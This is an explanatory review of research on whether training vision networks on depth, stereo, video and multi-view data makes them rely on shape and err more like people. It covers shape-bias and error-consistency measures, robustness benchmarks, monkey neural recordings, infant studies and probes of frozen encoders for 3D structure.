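# Learning 3D structure from depth, video and multiple views as a route to human-like machine vision

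## How networks trained on photographs differ from people, and how the difference is measured

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images. Since about 2012 its main tool has been the deep neural network, a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, whose values come from training on examples. Networks for object recognition usually train on still photographs from the web, each unrelated to the next. Human infants instead see a continuous, moving scene with two eyes, in which the same cup appears at many angles and distances in a single afternoon.

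Networks trained on photographs now match or beat people on many recognition tests, but they often do so differently. The best-known difference is that they tend to rely on surface texture where people rely on shape. One proposed remedy is to train networks on signals that carry three-dimensional (3D) structure, such as video, several views of one scene, or depth maps, which give the distance from the camera to the surface at each pixel. Researchers need more than one kind of measurement to tell what this training achieves, because a network might represent 3D structure internally without using it to label objects, or might use it and still make mistakes that no person would make.

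### Encoders, training and probes

An image enters a network as a grid of pixel values. The encoder, which makes up most of the network, turns that grid into a representation, a list of usually several hundred to a few thousand numbers that later stages use in place of the image. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network from 2015 that is still the standard baseline in this literature, produces 2,048 numbers per image. It is a convolutional neural network (CNN). Each layer of a CNN slides small filters across the picture, so early layers respond to tiny patches and later layers to larger regions. The main alternative, the vision transformer (ViT), cuts the image into square patches and relates every patch to every other at each layer.

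Training with labels requires photographs that people have labelled with class names, usually those in ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The encoder produces a representation of each photograph, and a final layer converts it into a probability for each class. A formula called the loss gives a higher value when the correct class receives a lower probability. An algorithm then adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the loss, and the process repeats with the next batch of photographs. This procedure doesn't specify how the network should tell a cat from an elephant, so the network can use any regularity that predicts the label.

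Self-supervised learning replaces labels with a task whose answers come from the data itself. In contrastive learning, software makes two altered copies of a photograph by cropping, recolouring or blurring it, and the network learns to give the two copies similar representations and different photographs dissimilar ones. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) describes the training objective of Meta's DINO networks as encouraging features to line up across several altered versions of the same image. Masked autoencoders learn by filling in hidden patches of an image. OpenAI's CLIP falls between labelled and self-supervised training because it learns to match photographs with their captions. All of these methods work on single photographs, and even two crops of one photograph come from the same camera position, so the training never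 requires the network to relate two viewpoints.

To find out what an encoder has learned, researchers often freeze it and train a linear probe on its output. The probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation for each class and picks the class with the highest sum. Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, often tested Google's ViT-22B this way. Because the probe is so simple, a good score means that the representation already contained the information in a form that is easy to read out. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, add that such probes give a favourable estimate of an encoder, though they cannot supply organisation that the representation lacks. If a probe recovers depth, for example, the representation contains depth information, but the network's object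 labels may not depend on it.

### The 2018 texture-bias experiment

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested two accounts of how CNNs recognise objects. The common account for some years had been that they combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. The rival account was that they rely mainly on texture, such as fur or feathers. When texture was removed by using silhouettes and line drawings, the networks did much worse than people. This could mean that they rely on texture, but it could also be because CNNs cope badly with any large change in how images look, and these networks had not been trained on line drawings. A cleaner test needed natural-looking images in which shape and texture indicated different objects.

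The team started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten in each of 16 everyday categories such as car, cat and chair, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. They kept only pictures that all four of their test networks classified correctly. They then used style transfer, an algorithm that redraws one picture with the textures of another, to produce 1,280 "cue-conflict" images. The best-known example shows the outline of a cat filled in with the texture of elephant skin.

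Ten people classified these images. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise to limit feedback processing in the brain, because the networks being compared only pass information forward. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. The researchers told them there was no right answer and did not mention shape or texture in the instructions. The networks classified the same images, and the researchers mapped the 1,000 ImageNet classes onto the same 16 categories.

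Some answers match neither the shape nor the texture. The score leaves these out and takes the share of shape answers among the rest:

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

People chose the shape in 95.9% of the answers that counted. ResNet-50 did so in 22.1%, VGG-16 in 17.2%, GoogLeNet in 31.2% and AlexNet in 42.9%. Given the cat in elephant skin, ResNet-50 assigned 63.9% probability to "Indian elephant". In 80 of the 1,280 images, the shape and the texture come from the same category, so standard scoring uses only the other 1,200. The usual reference value for adults is 0.96, and *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.90 for four-year-olds.

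The score is the number of shape answers divided by the number of shape and texture answers combined. Kim, Lee and colleagues point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) that a network with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers therefore gets the same 0.8 as one with 80% and 20%. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes the 2018 conclusion that these networks favour texture, partly because the texture cues also carry colour and fragments of outline.

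Geirhos and colleagues plausibly suggested that networks rely on texture because they can do well on ImageNet without learning anything more. Their evidence included BagNets, variants of ResNet-50 that can use only small patches of the image and so cannot learn how distant parts fit together. A BagNet restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels still places the right class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for the full ResNet-50. The team then built Stylized-ImageNet, in which every photograph takes on the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicts the class. When they trained and tested on these images, top-five accuracy was 10.0% for the 9-pixel BagNet and 79.0% for the full network.

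A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet had a shape bias of 81%. Its architecture was the same as that of the ordinary network, and only the training images differed. This result motivates the 3D proposal because it traces the texture bias to training images for which learning texture is enough. The retrained network was also more robust to noise and changes of contrast, though it had not trained on either, but it was less robust to blur. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network.

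Larger models now show a much stronger shape bias. Lu and colleagues put the typical value for networks at 20% to 40%, whatever the architecture or training data, but that range describes networks of roughly ImageNet scale and is too low for the biggest ones. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) reports about 60% for a large CLIP encoder. It also reports 53% to 74% for vision-language models, which join an image encoder to a language model and answer questions about pictures, when they were asked for a category. ViT-22B reaches 87%, and Google's image generator Imagen reaches 99% when used as a classifier. The claim that neural networks in general prefer texture is therefore out of date, although most models still have a weaker shape bias than people.

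Gavrikov and colleagues also changed the wording of the question without changing the network. Prompts that favoured shape or texture moved the shape bias as high as 72% and as low as 49%, with little effect on accuracy. Because the encoder stayed the same, its representation must have contained both cues, and the later stages determined which one the answer followed. A network can therefore contain shape information even when its answers follow texture.

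### Error consistency

Shape bias is a preference measured on one set of artificial images. A more general comparison between a network and a person is whether they get the same images wrong. Accuracy doesn't show this, because two observers who each get 80% right might miss the same images or entirely different ones.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency for this purpose. They borrowed a statistic called Cohen's kappa, which social scientists use to measure agreement between raters. For each image, one records only whether each observer was right or wrong. Observed agreement is the share of images on which both were right or both were wrong. Expected agreement is the share that two unrelated observers with the same accuracies would reach by chance. If the accuracies are p1 and p2, it equals p1 × p2 + (1 − p1) × (1 − p2). Then:

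kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two observers each classify 80 of 100 images correctly. By chance, both would be right on 64 images and both wrong on 4, so the expected agreement is 68%. If they actually agree on 84 images, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Each observer made 20 mistakes, and 12 of these were on the same images, compared with the 4 expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means the errors overlap no more than chance would predict, and a kappa of 1 means both observers fail on exactly the same images.

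*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) interprets kappa as a proportion of copied responses. When two observers are equally accurate, kappa is the proportion of responses that one would have to copy from the other, answering the rest independently, to produce the observed overlap. In the example, one observer would have to copy half of the responses.

On the cue-conflict images, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann found an average kappa of 0.331 between pairs of people and only 0.068 between ResNet-50 and people. Networks agreed with one another far more than with people. ResNet-50 had a kappa of 0.711 with CORnet-S, which has feedback connections and was modelled on the primate visual system. Across sixteen CNNs, higher ImageNet accuracy went with greater consistency with people on silhouettes, but not on cue-conflict images or line drawings.

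Error consistency, as measured by kappa, depends on accuracy more than its formula suggests. If a person is right on 80 of 100 images and a network on 95, kappa is only 0.35 even when the person also gets all five of the network's errors wrong. Estimates of kappa are also noisy. Klein and colleagues reanalysed a widely used benchmark of 52 networks and found that every network's confidence interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking. An interval can span 0.2 with 400 trials, and they recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer. The gap between people and machines remained in their reanalysis, but many of the reported differences between networks did not. An increase of two or three hundredths in error consistency is therefore very weak evidence on its own that a training method makes a network's errors more like a person's.

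Athreya and Malladi tested 45 models, including recent commercial versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, on 80 black silhouettes from the 2018 study and compared them with the ten original observers. The people averaged 71.9% correct, and 34 of the models did better. The average kappa between two people was 0.489, and only Claude Opus 4.6 (0.589), GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Pro reached it. Claude Sonnet 5 was more accurate than Claude Opus 4.6, at 82.5% against 77.5%, but its kappa was only 0.319. Some models can now match human error patterns on this task, but accuracy is a poor guide to which ones do. The exact order of the models deserves little weight because 80 images is a small set.

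### Agreement on which parts of an image matter

Two observers can label the same photograph "dog" for different reasons, one because of the dog's muzzle and the other because of the lawn behind it. The online game ClickMe collects evidence of which parts of an image people consider diagnostic. Players mark these parts to teach a "virtual student", which is a neural network, to recognise objects. The marks from many players together form an importance map of the image. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, report that these maps agree closely across individuals and that the marked regions help people recognise the object more than merely eye-catching regions do.

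To make the corresponding map for a network, researchers use calculus to compute how much a small change in each pixel's value would alter the network's score for its chosen class, and then smooth the result. They measure agreement by correlating the human map with the network's map for each image. In the comparison by Linsley and colleagues, the network that best matched the human maps was a ResNet-50 trained to resist deliberate attacks. It captured about half of the variance in those maps, and agreement fell among more accurate networks.

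The method compares what people believe is diagnostic with what a network is sensitive to, although these are not quite the same kind of thing. It can still show that a network relies on backgrounds or watermarks, which no accuracy score would reveal.

### Robustness tests

Robustness is how well accuracy survives when the images change. Researchers measure it with standard test sets, most of which borrow ImageNet's classes so that a network trained on ImageNet can sit the test unmodified:

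- ImageNet-R contains 30,000 renditions of 200 classes, among them paintings, cartoons, toys and embroidery.
- ImageNet-Sketch contains about 50,000 black-and-white drawings across all 1,000 classes, which keep the outline and lose most of the colour and texture.
- ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unaltered photographs that its makers chose because a ResNet-50 misclassified them.
- ImageNet-Vid-Robust contains groups of neighbouring video frames that look nearly identical to a person, and a network gets credit only if it labels the whole group correctly.
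- ImageNet-3DCC adds fog, blur, changed lighting and other damage in a way that follows the estimated depth of the scene, so that fog, for instance, thickens with distance.
- PUG, short for Photorealistic Unreal Graphics, consists of computer-rendered scenes in which experimenters control an object's pose, size, texture, background and lighting separately.
- Adversarial examples are images with an added change, usually too faint for a person to notice, that an attacker has calculated to make the network answer wrongly.

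These test sets do not all measure the same ability. A network that recognizes sketches may still fail on adversarial images, and only some of the sets involve geometry. Collections of billions of web images include many cartoons and drawings, so a high score on ImageNet-R is weaker evidence of a general ability in a model trained on them than in one trained only on ImageNet photographs.

### Why accuracy, robustness and human alignment come apart

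Human alignment here means agreement between a network and people in their judgements, their errors or the image regions they use. It does not always rise with accuracy and robustness, although authors sometimes write as though it does. People make mistakes, and a network that never errs cannot share them, so its error consistency (kappa) with any fallible person is exactly zero. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, calculated the best possible combinations of accuracy and error consistency for a benchmark of 17 tests built from distorted, stylised and otherwise unusual images. The highest error consistency that any classifier could reach with the human participants is 0.674, and it requires an accuracy of 0.67, a little below the human average. As accuracy rises from there towards 100%, the highest attainable consistency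 falls towards zero.

Real models show the same separation. The table gives Wolff and colleagues' figures for people and three large models on that benchmark. OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 is an openly available relative of CLIP. The accuracy column covers all 17 tests, so it measures robustness. The human entry for error consistency is the average agreement between people.

| Observer | Shape bias | Error consistency with people | Accuracy on altered images |
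|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| ViT-22B | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Imagen | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.71 |

ViT-22B is more robust than people on these tests and has a shape bias fairly close to theirs, yet its error consistency is the lowest in the table. OpenCLIP has a much lower shape bias than ViT-22B but almost the same error consistency. Imagen's shape bias is slightly higher than people's, but its error consistency with people is still well below that between people. So a model can be robust or have a high shape bias without making human-like errors.

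How closely a network matches people also depends on the task, so a claim that some kind of training makes networks "more human-like" means little unless the task is specified. Besides the silhouettes, Athreya and Malladi tested their 45 models on counting the colours in a scatterplot and on picking the least similar of three coloured marks or three photographed objects. The models' rankings on different tasks correlated only weakly, between 0.15 and 0.62. DINOv2 was the best encoder at matching human choices about colour and CLIP was the best on objects, but each was middling on the other task.

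## The argument that depth, motion and multiple views teach shape

Training on Stylized-ImageNet, a set of photographs repainted in the style of random artworks, showed that changing the images alone can make a network rely on shape. Animals don't learn from images like these, and supporters of 3D training think that ordinary visual experience pushes a learner towards shape more naturally. In *Enhancing 2D Representation Learning with a 3D Prior*, Aygün, Dhar and colleagues (2024) point out that people get rich 3D information from having two eyes and from moving, whereas most self-supervised networks learn from single flat images. They add that recognition based on shape has proved more robust than recognition based on texture.

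The argument has four steps, and any of them could fail while the others hold:

1. Depth, motion and changes of viewpoint carry information about shape that surface texture cannot imitate. A flat patterned surface that produced the same measurements as a solid object would refute this.
2. A network that learns to predict these signals, or to relate several views, must encode shape. A network that did the training task well, but from whose representation no probe could recover shape, would refute this.
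3. A network that encodes shape will use it to recognise objects. Networks that demonstrably contain shape information, but whose labels still follow texture when the two conflict, would refute this.
4. Recognition by shape is more robust and more human-like. If networks that relied more on shape were no more robust, or made errors no closer to people's, this would be wrong.

The last claim is already in some difficulty, because ViT-22B and Imagen have a strong shape bias but low error consistency with people.

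### What two eyes and a moving camera measure

Place two identical cameras side by side, a distance B apart, both facing straight ahead. Each camera projects a point onto its image at a horizontal position equal to f times the point's sideways offset divided by its distance Z, where f is the focal length in pixels. If the point's offset from the left camera is X, its offset from the right camera is X − B. The two image positions are therefore fX/Z and f(X − B)/Z. The difference between them is the disparity:

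d = fB / Z

The offset X cancels, so disparity depends only on distance once the cameras are fixed. With f = 500 pixels and B = 6.5 cm, roughly the distance between human eyes, a point 1 m away shifts by 32.5 pixels between the two images and a point 2 m away shifts by 16.25 pixels.

If the nearest point of a football is 1 m from the cameras, its visible rim is about 10 cm farther away. The disparity therefore falls from 32.5 pixels at the centre to about 29.5 at the rim, following the curve of the ball. A photograph of the same football, pinned flat to a wall 1 m away, has a disparity of 32.5 pixels everywhere. Tilting the photograph makes the disparity vary, but only linearly across the image, because 1/Z varies that way on any flat surface. The picture printed on the paper doesn't affect the disparities, and by the same reasoning a cat sculpture covered in elephant skin would have the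 disparities of a cat.

These differences shrink quickly with distance. A small change in depth, ΔZ, changes the disparity by about fBΔZ/Z², so at 4 m the centre and rim of the football differ by only a fifth of a pixel. Measuring disparity also requires correspondence, which means working out which point in the left image matches which point in the right. A blank wall has nothing to match, and repeating wallpaper produces many false matches. Surface texture makes the matching possible, so a network trained on a disparity task still benefits from representing texture.

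Motion parallax follows the same formula, but the two views come from one camera at different times. If the camera moves sideways by a distance T between two frames, a stationary point shifts by fT/Z. Someone who walks at 1 m per second while filming at 30 frames per second moves 3.3 cm per frame, which shifts a point 1 m away by 16.7 pixels and a point 2 m away by 8.3. Over one second the camera moves 1 m, and even a point 10 m away shifts by 50 pixels. Motion can therefore reveal depth at distances where the eyes are too close together to reveal much.

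Depth is harder to recover from video than from a pair of cameras, however. When a camera only turns on the spot, the image shifts by an amount that does not depend on depth, so a panning shot contains no parallax. Objects that move independently add their own shifts. Scale is also ambiguous, because the video would look identical if the scene and the camera's path both doubled in size. With a stereo pair, a known B sets the scale.

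Views from widely separated positions also show surfaces that the first view hides. Two eyes 6.5 cm apart see almost the same side of a football, while a camera moved around it can capture the whole surface. Matching points between views becomes harder as the views diverge. A depth map avoids matching because it gives Z directly, but it covers only the surfaces visible from one position.

The claim that texture cannot imitate these signals is therefore geometrically sound. But it concerns what is available during training, and most recognition tests use single flat pictures. The cue-conflict images contain no disparity or parallax, so what a network learned from depth can affect its score only if it transfers to outlines and shading.

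### Whether the training task forces a network to encode shape

Whether depth, motion and multiple views teach a network shape depends on the training task. To predict the distance to every pixel well, a network must represent something about the layout of surfaces. But if it only has to give similar representations to two views of one object, it can rely on texture and colour, which are often the best clue that the views belong together. A mug's outline, for example, is very different from the side and from above, but its glaze looks much the same. Training a network to match views in this way could therefore strengthen a preference for texture.

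Learning from images that appear close together in time has the same problem. *Invariant visual object and face learning in the ventral cortical visual pathway* describes VisNet, a model of the visual cortex that learns from how an object's image changes over a few seconds. Its "trace" learning rule uses a running record of recent activity, so that successive views come to activate the same units. The paper suggests that deep networks may perform differently from people because they train on large sets of labelled images instead. This is plausible, but linking successive views teaches a network which images show the same object without determining which features it uses to match them.

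Predicting the next frame of a video requires more, because nearer surfaces cover and uncover farther ones as things move. *Brain-like border ownership signals support prediction of natural videos* examined PredNet, a network trained on such prediction. PredNet developed border-ownership signals, which indicate which side of an edge belongs to the object in front. These signals resembled the responses of neurons in the primate visual cortex in many respects. This is evidence that prediction can produce part of what the argument requires. But the signals indicate which surface is in front, not how that surface curves, and the study could not easily test whether the resemblance to neurons extends to depth.

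### Whether a network that encodes shape will use it

The argument is weakest where it moves from learning depth to recognizing objects by shape. Learning to predict depth does not by itself teach a model the names of objects, so researchers usually add a classifier and train it on labels. That classifier can still rely on texture if texture predicts the labels well. Training on 3D tasks would change this only if it made the encoder discard some texture information or made shape easier to read out than texture.

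*Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which networks readily lost a preference for shape. People and networks learned to sort unfamiliar figures into categories. Overall shape identified the category, and so did one other feature, such as the position of a small patch or the colour of one segment. People relied strongly on shape, while networks relied on the other feature. People could not learn some of these other features even when nothing else identified the category. The experimenters also tested networks that had already acquired a shape bias from training on images in which shape predicted the category and texture did not. These networks also came to rely on the non-shape features when they learned the new figures, even when the experimenters froze 49 of the 50 layers of a ResNet-50 so that only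 the last could change.

Bowers and colleagues infer that different training histories do not explain why people and networks differ in shape bias. The experiment does not support so broad a conclusion, because it tested only one kind of history, still images without depth or motion. It does support the narrower conclusion that the shape-biased encoder still contained the patch and colour information in an easily readable form, since retraining one layer with the others frozen was enough to bring it back. The same could easily be true of an encoder trained on depth.

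### The developmental case

Infants receive all the signals the argument relies on. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) summarises research showing that young children get dense, visually varied experience of fairly few objects and places, along with depth from stereo vision and a sense of their own movement from the balance organs of the inner ear. By contrast, ImageNet has more than a thousand photographs per class, mostly of different objects, each shown from one side.

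*Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2024) reviews experiments on when some of these abilities appear. Richard Held and collaborators showed infants pairs of displays through stereo glasses and recorded which display they looked at longer. Between 10 and 20 weeks of age, most infants began to prefer surfaces that appeared to vary in depth.

Sensitivity to motion is more clearly linked to objects. Philip Kellman and Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod whose middle was hidden behind a block until the infants lost interest. They then removed the block to reveal either a complete rod or two short pieces with a gap between them. Infants look longer at what seems new. Those who had seen a stationary rod showed no sign of having expected either display, but those who had seen the two visible ends move together treated the complete rod as familiar. This held even when the rod moved only towards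 and away from the infants, and when they moved along with it so that its image stayed centred in their view. The infants therefore used motion through 3D space to perceive the two ends as one object, whether or not the image moved sideways.

Other evidence in Spelke's review suggests a less direct route from 3D perception to recognition. Fei Xu and Susan Carey showed ten-month-olds a toy duck and a child's shoe that emerged in turn from opposite sides of one screen, never both at once. When the screen was removed, the infants were no more surprised to find one object than two. They had looked longer during the sequence when the objects differed than when both were shoes, so they had noticed the difference in form, but they did not use it to work out how many objects there were. Spelke concludes that infants of this age track objects by their paths through space and not by their forms. Tracking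 is a different task from naming, so the result does not contradict the 3D argument, but it shows that a visual system can register form without relying on it.

### Why more photographs may not be enough

Drew Linsley and Thomas Serre, vision scientists at Brown University, have argued in several papers that training on larger collections of photographs is now making networks less like biological vision. If so, that is a reason to try a new kind of training data.

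Part of their evidence comes from recordings of neurons in monkeys' inferotemporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of the visual system that is important for recognising objects. Researchers record these neurons while the animal looks at pictures. They then find the weighted combination of a network's internal responses that best reproduces each neuron's activity, and test it on pictures left out of the fitting. In the 2025 review by Linsley and colleagues, networks that recognised objects better also predicted IT neurons better, up to about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, where they explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Beyond that point, more accurate networks predicted the neurons less well.

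A second set of recordings showed the same pattern. This time the monkeys fixated different places in each photograph, which produced a map of how strongly each part drove the neurons. Among several hundred publicly available networks, EVA-02 (2023) matched the neurons only about as well as MobileNetV3 (2019), even though EVA-02 outperforms people on a carefully relabelled version of ImageNet. Neither the number of layers nor the variety of training data explained the differences among the more accurate models. The most accurate networks had also begun to use features such as background texture, which would explain why their agreement with the ClickMe maps fell steeply.

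The recordings with maps are a narrow sample. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) first compared them with networks in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, using 95 neurons from two monkeys. The neurons lay in regions that respond strongly to faces, and each monkey saw only 14 photographs. The decline also appears in three other sets of IT recordings made with different images, so it probably isn't due to the particular 28 photographs used. Behaviour does not always follow the same trend, as the rising shape bias of very large models shows.

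In the 2023 comparison, neither self-supervised training on photographs nor adversarial training removed the trade-off. This is a good reason to doubt that scale and a different loss will be enough. It supports 3D training only indirectly, because the networks in these comparisons learned from still images, some with captions, and nobody had tested the proposed alternative.

### Generating a more natural visual diet

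*Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (Linsley and Serre, 2023) proposes creating that alternative with neural radiance fields. A neural radiance field is a small network that learns one scene from photographs taken at known positions. Given a point in space and a viewing direction, it returns a colour and a density. Software combines these values along each pixel's line of sight to draw the scene from a new position. The 2025 review adds Gaussian splatting to the proposal, which represents the scene as many soft coloured blobs and projects them onto the image. Either method lets an experimenter draw two views 6.5 cm apart and move both along any path, producing stereo video from one set of photographs.

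The training task matters as much as the data, and Linsley and Serre think the right task very likely hasn't been discovered yet. They name two candidates. Slow feature analysis looks for properties that change slowly while the pixels change quickly, such as an object's identity as the viewer walks past it. In predictive coding, the network predicts its next input and learns from the error.

They acknowledge that earlier training on first-person video had brought little benefit, and suggest that the datasets were too small. The 2025 review calls the earlier results mixed and makes the same suggestion. Small datasets could be blamed for almost any disappointing result, but this explanation can be tested. If it is correct, the advantage of 3D data over photographs should grow as the amount of data increases.

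Large datasets of this kind now exist. *StereoGaussians* (2026) used about 324,000 calibrated stereo pairs and 3.24 million target images to train a network that draws new views of a scene. The pairs come from only 803 scenes, or about 400 pairs per scene, so the variety of objects is far smaller than in ImageNet. An infant's world is also repetitive, but a network that has to recognise a thousand kinds of object needs examples of them somewhere in its training data.

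The geometry can also be unreliable. *Generating Synthetic Stereo Datasets using 3D Gaussian Splatting and Expert Knowledge Transfer* (2025) found that methods for rendering new views recover poor geometry from scenes captured outside controlled conditions. It therefore kept the rendered images but took the disparities from a separate stereo model, FoundationStereo. Such errors matter more when the training task requires correct depth values than when the network only has to relate one image to another.

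### Whether the data or the architecture is at fault

Linsley and Serre wrote their paper as a commentary on the article by Bowers and colleagues, which they read as blaming the networks' architecture. Their main counter-evidence is that existing architectures predict neurons better when they are trained differently. In the 2023 study by Linsley and colleagues, six such networks learned ImageNet labels while an extra term in the loss pushed them to use the image regions that people had marked as important. These networks predicted the monkeys' neurons significantly better than the best of the other networks. However, the improvement came from people indicating where to look, and it remains an open question whether depth and motion would lead a network to the same regions without that guidance.

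The best evidence on the other side concerns which aspects of shape networks use. Bowers and colleagues cite a test in which networks had more trouble with silhouettes given jagged contours than with silhouettes whose parts had been rearranged. People show the opposite pattern, which suggests that people depend on the whole form and networks on short pieces of outline. In another experiment, participants learned objects made of a few connected lines. They rarely confused an object with a variant in which one line had moved from above its neighbour to below it, but often confused it with a variant that changed more pixels while keeping every such relation. Networks mistook both variants for the original, even after direct training on these relations.

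That last failure is hard to attribute to inadequate training images, because the training had supplied the missing information. It is also relevant to the final step of the 3D argument, since a network could learn to rely on shape but use a different kind of shape from people. These experiments tested networks from 2021 or earlier, so they would need to be repeated on current models before they could count as evidence against neural networks in general.

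The two camps are closer than their exchange suggests. In their 2023 reply to the commentaries, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues deny that they want to abandon deep networks and agree that researchers should train them on data closer to human experience, but they add that the architecture may still need major changes, for instance to represent how parts relate. In another commentary, Summerfield and Thompson see problems with both architecture and training. They argue that networks trained to label objects resemble only one of the brain's two main visual pathways, the one that identifies things. The other represents where things are and guides action, and people with damage to it can fail to combine an object's parts. In their view, a network needs both pathways, and training on tasks such as understanding a scene or reaching for something, before it will treat objects as objects.

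### How much may be built in

Spelke's work also raises the possibility that evolution supplied some of the knowledge that models would learn from data under the 3D proposal. Eleanor Gibson and collaborators tested animals on a "visual cliff", a platform with a shallow drop on one side and an apparently deep one on the other, both covered by clear, solid glass. Rats raised in the dark avoided the deep side the first time they saw light. Cats raised in the dark walked on both sides at first, but came to avoid the deep side as their vision improved, although they had always been safe there. Neuroscientists have since found that the retinas of fetal mice generate waves of activity that resemble the image motion an animal sees as it walks, so some preparation for seeing depth may happen before the eyes receive any light.

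Spelke extends this to objects. Newborn infants and newly hatched chicks already treat objects as solid things that persist when hidden and move along continuous paths. Spelke considers this core knowledge that guides later learning. In *How do babies come to know what babies know?*, Moore and Lewkowicz (2024) object that calling this knowledge an innate product of evolution leaves the mechanisms of its development unexplained. Even if they are right, the early appearance of these abilities weakens the comparison between networks and infants. A network that starts from random numbers might need far more visual experience than an infant gets, or some built-in assumptions, to reach the same point.

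Bonnen and colleagues take their results as support for the empiricist view that general learning from structured experience is enough. They tested VGGT, a network trained to estimate depth and camera position from several images of one scene, and found that it matched human accuracy at judging which of three images shows a different object. Neither its architecture nor its training task contains assumptions specific to objects, so this judgement, at least, does not require them. The result is weaker evidence about how infants learn, because VGGT builds on an encoder already trained on photographs, and its own training supplied depth values and camera positions in a fixed global frame. An infant has only the difference between two retinal images and a sense of its own movement.

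## What networks already learn about 3D from photographs alone

VGGT began as an encoder trained on photographs. *Last-Layer-Centric Feature Recombination* (2026) points out that VGGT, the Depth Anything depth-estimation models and the geometry model MoGe all benefit substantially from starting with the parameters of a DINO network. When such a model does well on a 3D test, some of its success may come from the earlier training on photographs. Showing that 3D training adds something therefore requires knowing how much 3D information the encoder contains without it.

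A single photograph contains clues to depth, even without disparity or parallax. Near objects cover parts of far ones, familiar things look smaller at a distance, and shading changes as a surface curves away from the light. A network might pick up these clues while learning to recognise objects, since they help separate an object from its background.

### Testing frozen encoders for 3D structure

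In *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024) proposed that a 3D-aware encoder should represent the surface visible in an image and should represent a given point on an object the same way after the camera moves. They tested for both abilities in 26 publicly available encoders covering ten training methods, with the encoders' weights frozen.

To test for depth, they trained a small convolutional network on features from several levels of the encoder. This probe is more powerful than the usual linear one. They chose it because nothing requires a network to store depth in a linearly readable form. For photographs of rooms, the probe divided the range from 0 to 10 m into 256 intervals, estimated a probability for each interval at each pixel, and took the average of the intervals' centres weighted by those probabilities. With d for the true distance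 and d′ for the prediction, a pixel counted as correct if

max(d′/d, d/d′) < 1.25

For a wall 2 m away, any answer between 1.6 m and 2.5 m passes.

A probe of the same design predicted each pixel's surface normal, the direction at right angles to the surface at that point. A tabletop's normal points up and a wall's points into the room, whatever their distance from the camera. The room images came from NYU, a dataset recorded with a depth-sensing camera, and the object images came from NAVI, which has 36 objects photographed in many poses and settings. Scale is ambiguous in a single photograph, as it is in video, so the team rescaled depth in NAVI to run from 0 at the object's nearest point to 1 at its farthest.

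Matching points between views needed no training. For each point in one image, software found the point in the other image with the most similar features. It then kept the 1,000 matches that were most clearly better than their second-best candidates. The score was the share of these matches that landed close enough to the correct point.

The table gives results for six encoders. The depth columns show the percentage of pixels that met the criterion. The matching columns show the percentage of correct matches between photographs of the same object, using the layer where each encoder had its best average.

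| Encoder | Training signal | Depth, rooms | Depth, objects | Matching, views 0–30° apart | Matching, views 90–120° apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Photographs alone | 93.4 | 68.8 | 90.6 | 32.0 |
| DeiT III | Class labels | 86.9 | 59.7 | 91.5 | 22.0 |
| Stable Diffusion | Generating images from captions | 82.6 | 51.9 | 91.2 | 11.1 |
| MiDaS | Depth maps | 78.7 | 58.5 | 82.2 | 22.9 |
| Masked autoencoder | Photographs alone | 67.9 | 36.3 | 76.9 | 11.1 |
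| CLIP | Matching captions | 52.1 | 25.0 | 42.3 | 10.7 |

DINOv2 did best on depth, and its probe recovered details as fine as a cow's ear or the legs of a desk chair. Stable Diffusion came close to it on surface normals. CLIP and the masked autoencoder produced blurry maps that seem to reflect rough rules such as "pixels on the floor are close". Such rules work fairly well in rooms, where floors and ceilings are in predictable places, but much less well for objects in varied poses, so the object scores are the better test. DINOv2 may also have had an advantage on rooms, because Meta used NYU among other datasets to select its training photographs, but it led on objects too.

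The MiDaS result fits poorly with the argument for 3D training. MiDaS trained on depth maps, and its encoder is larger than that of the DINOv2 in the table. A DINOv2 the same size as MiDaS's encoder scored 94.8% on rooms and 71.4% on objects, well ahead of MiDaS on both. The two networks learned from different collections of images, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training signal. But it shows that a network trained on depth can be a poorer source of depth information than one trained only on photographs.

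CLIP's weakness has no single explanation. Training it on other collections of captioned images made almost no difference, and Stable Diffusion learned from one of those collections. But replacing CLIP's vision transformer with a convolutional network raised its depth score on images of rooms from about 52% to 78%. The same change did not consistently help networks trained by other methods, so what a network learns about depth seems to depend on its architecture and training task together.

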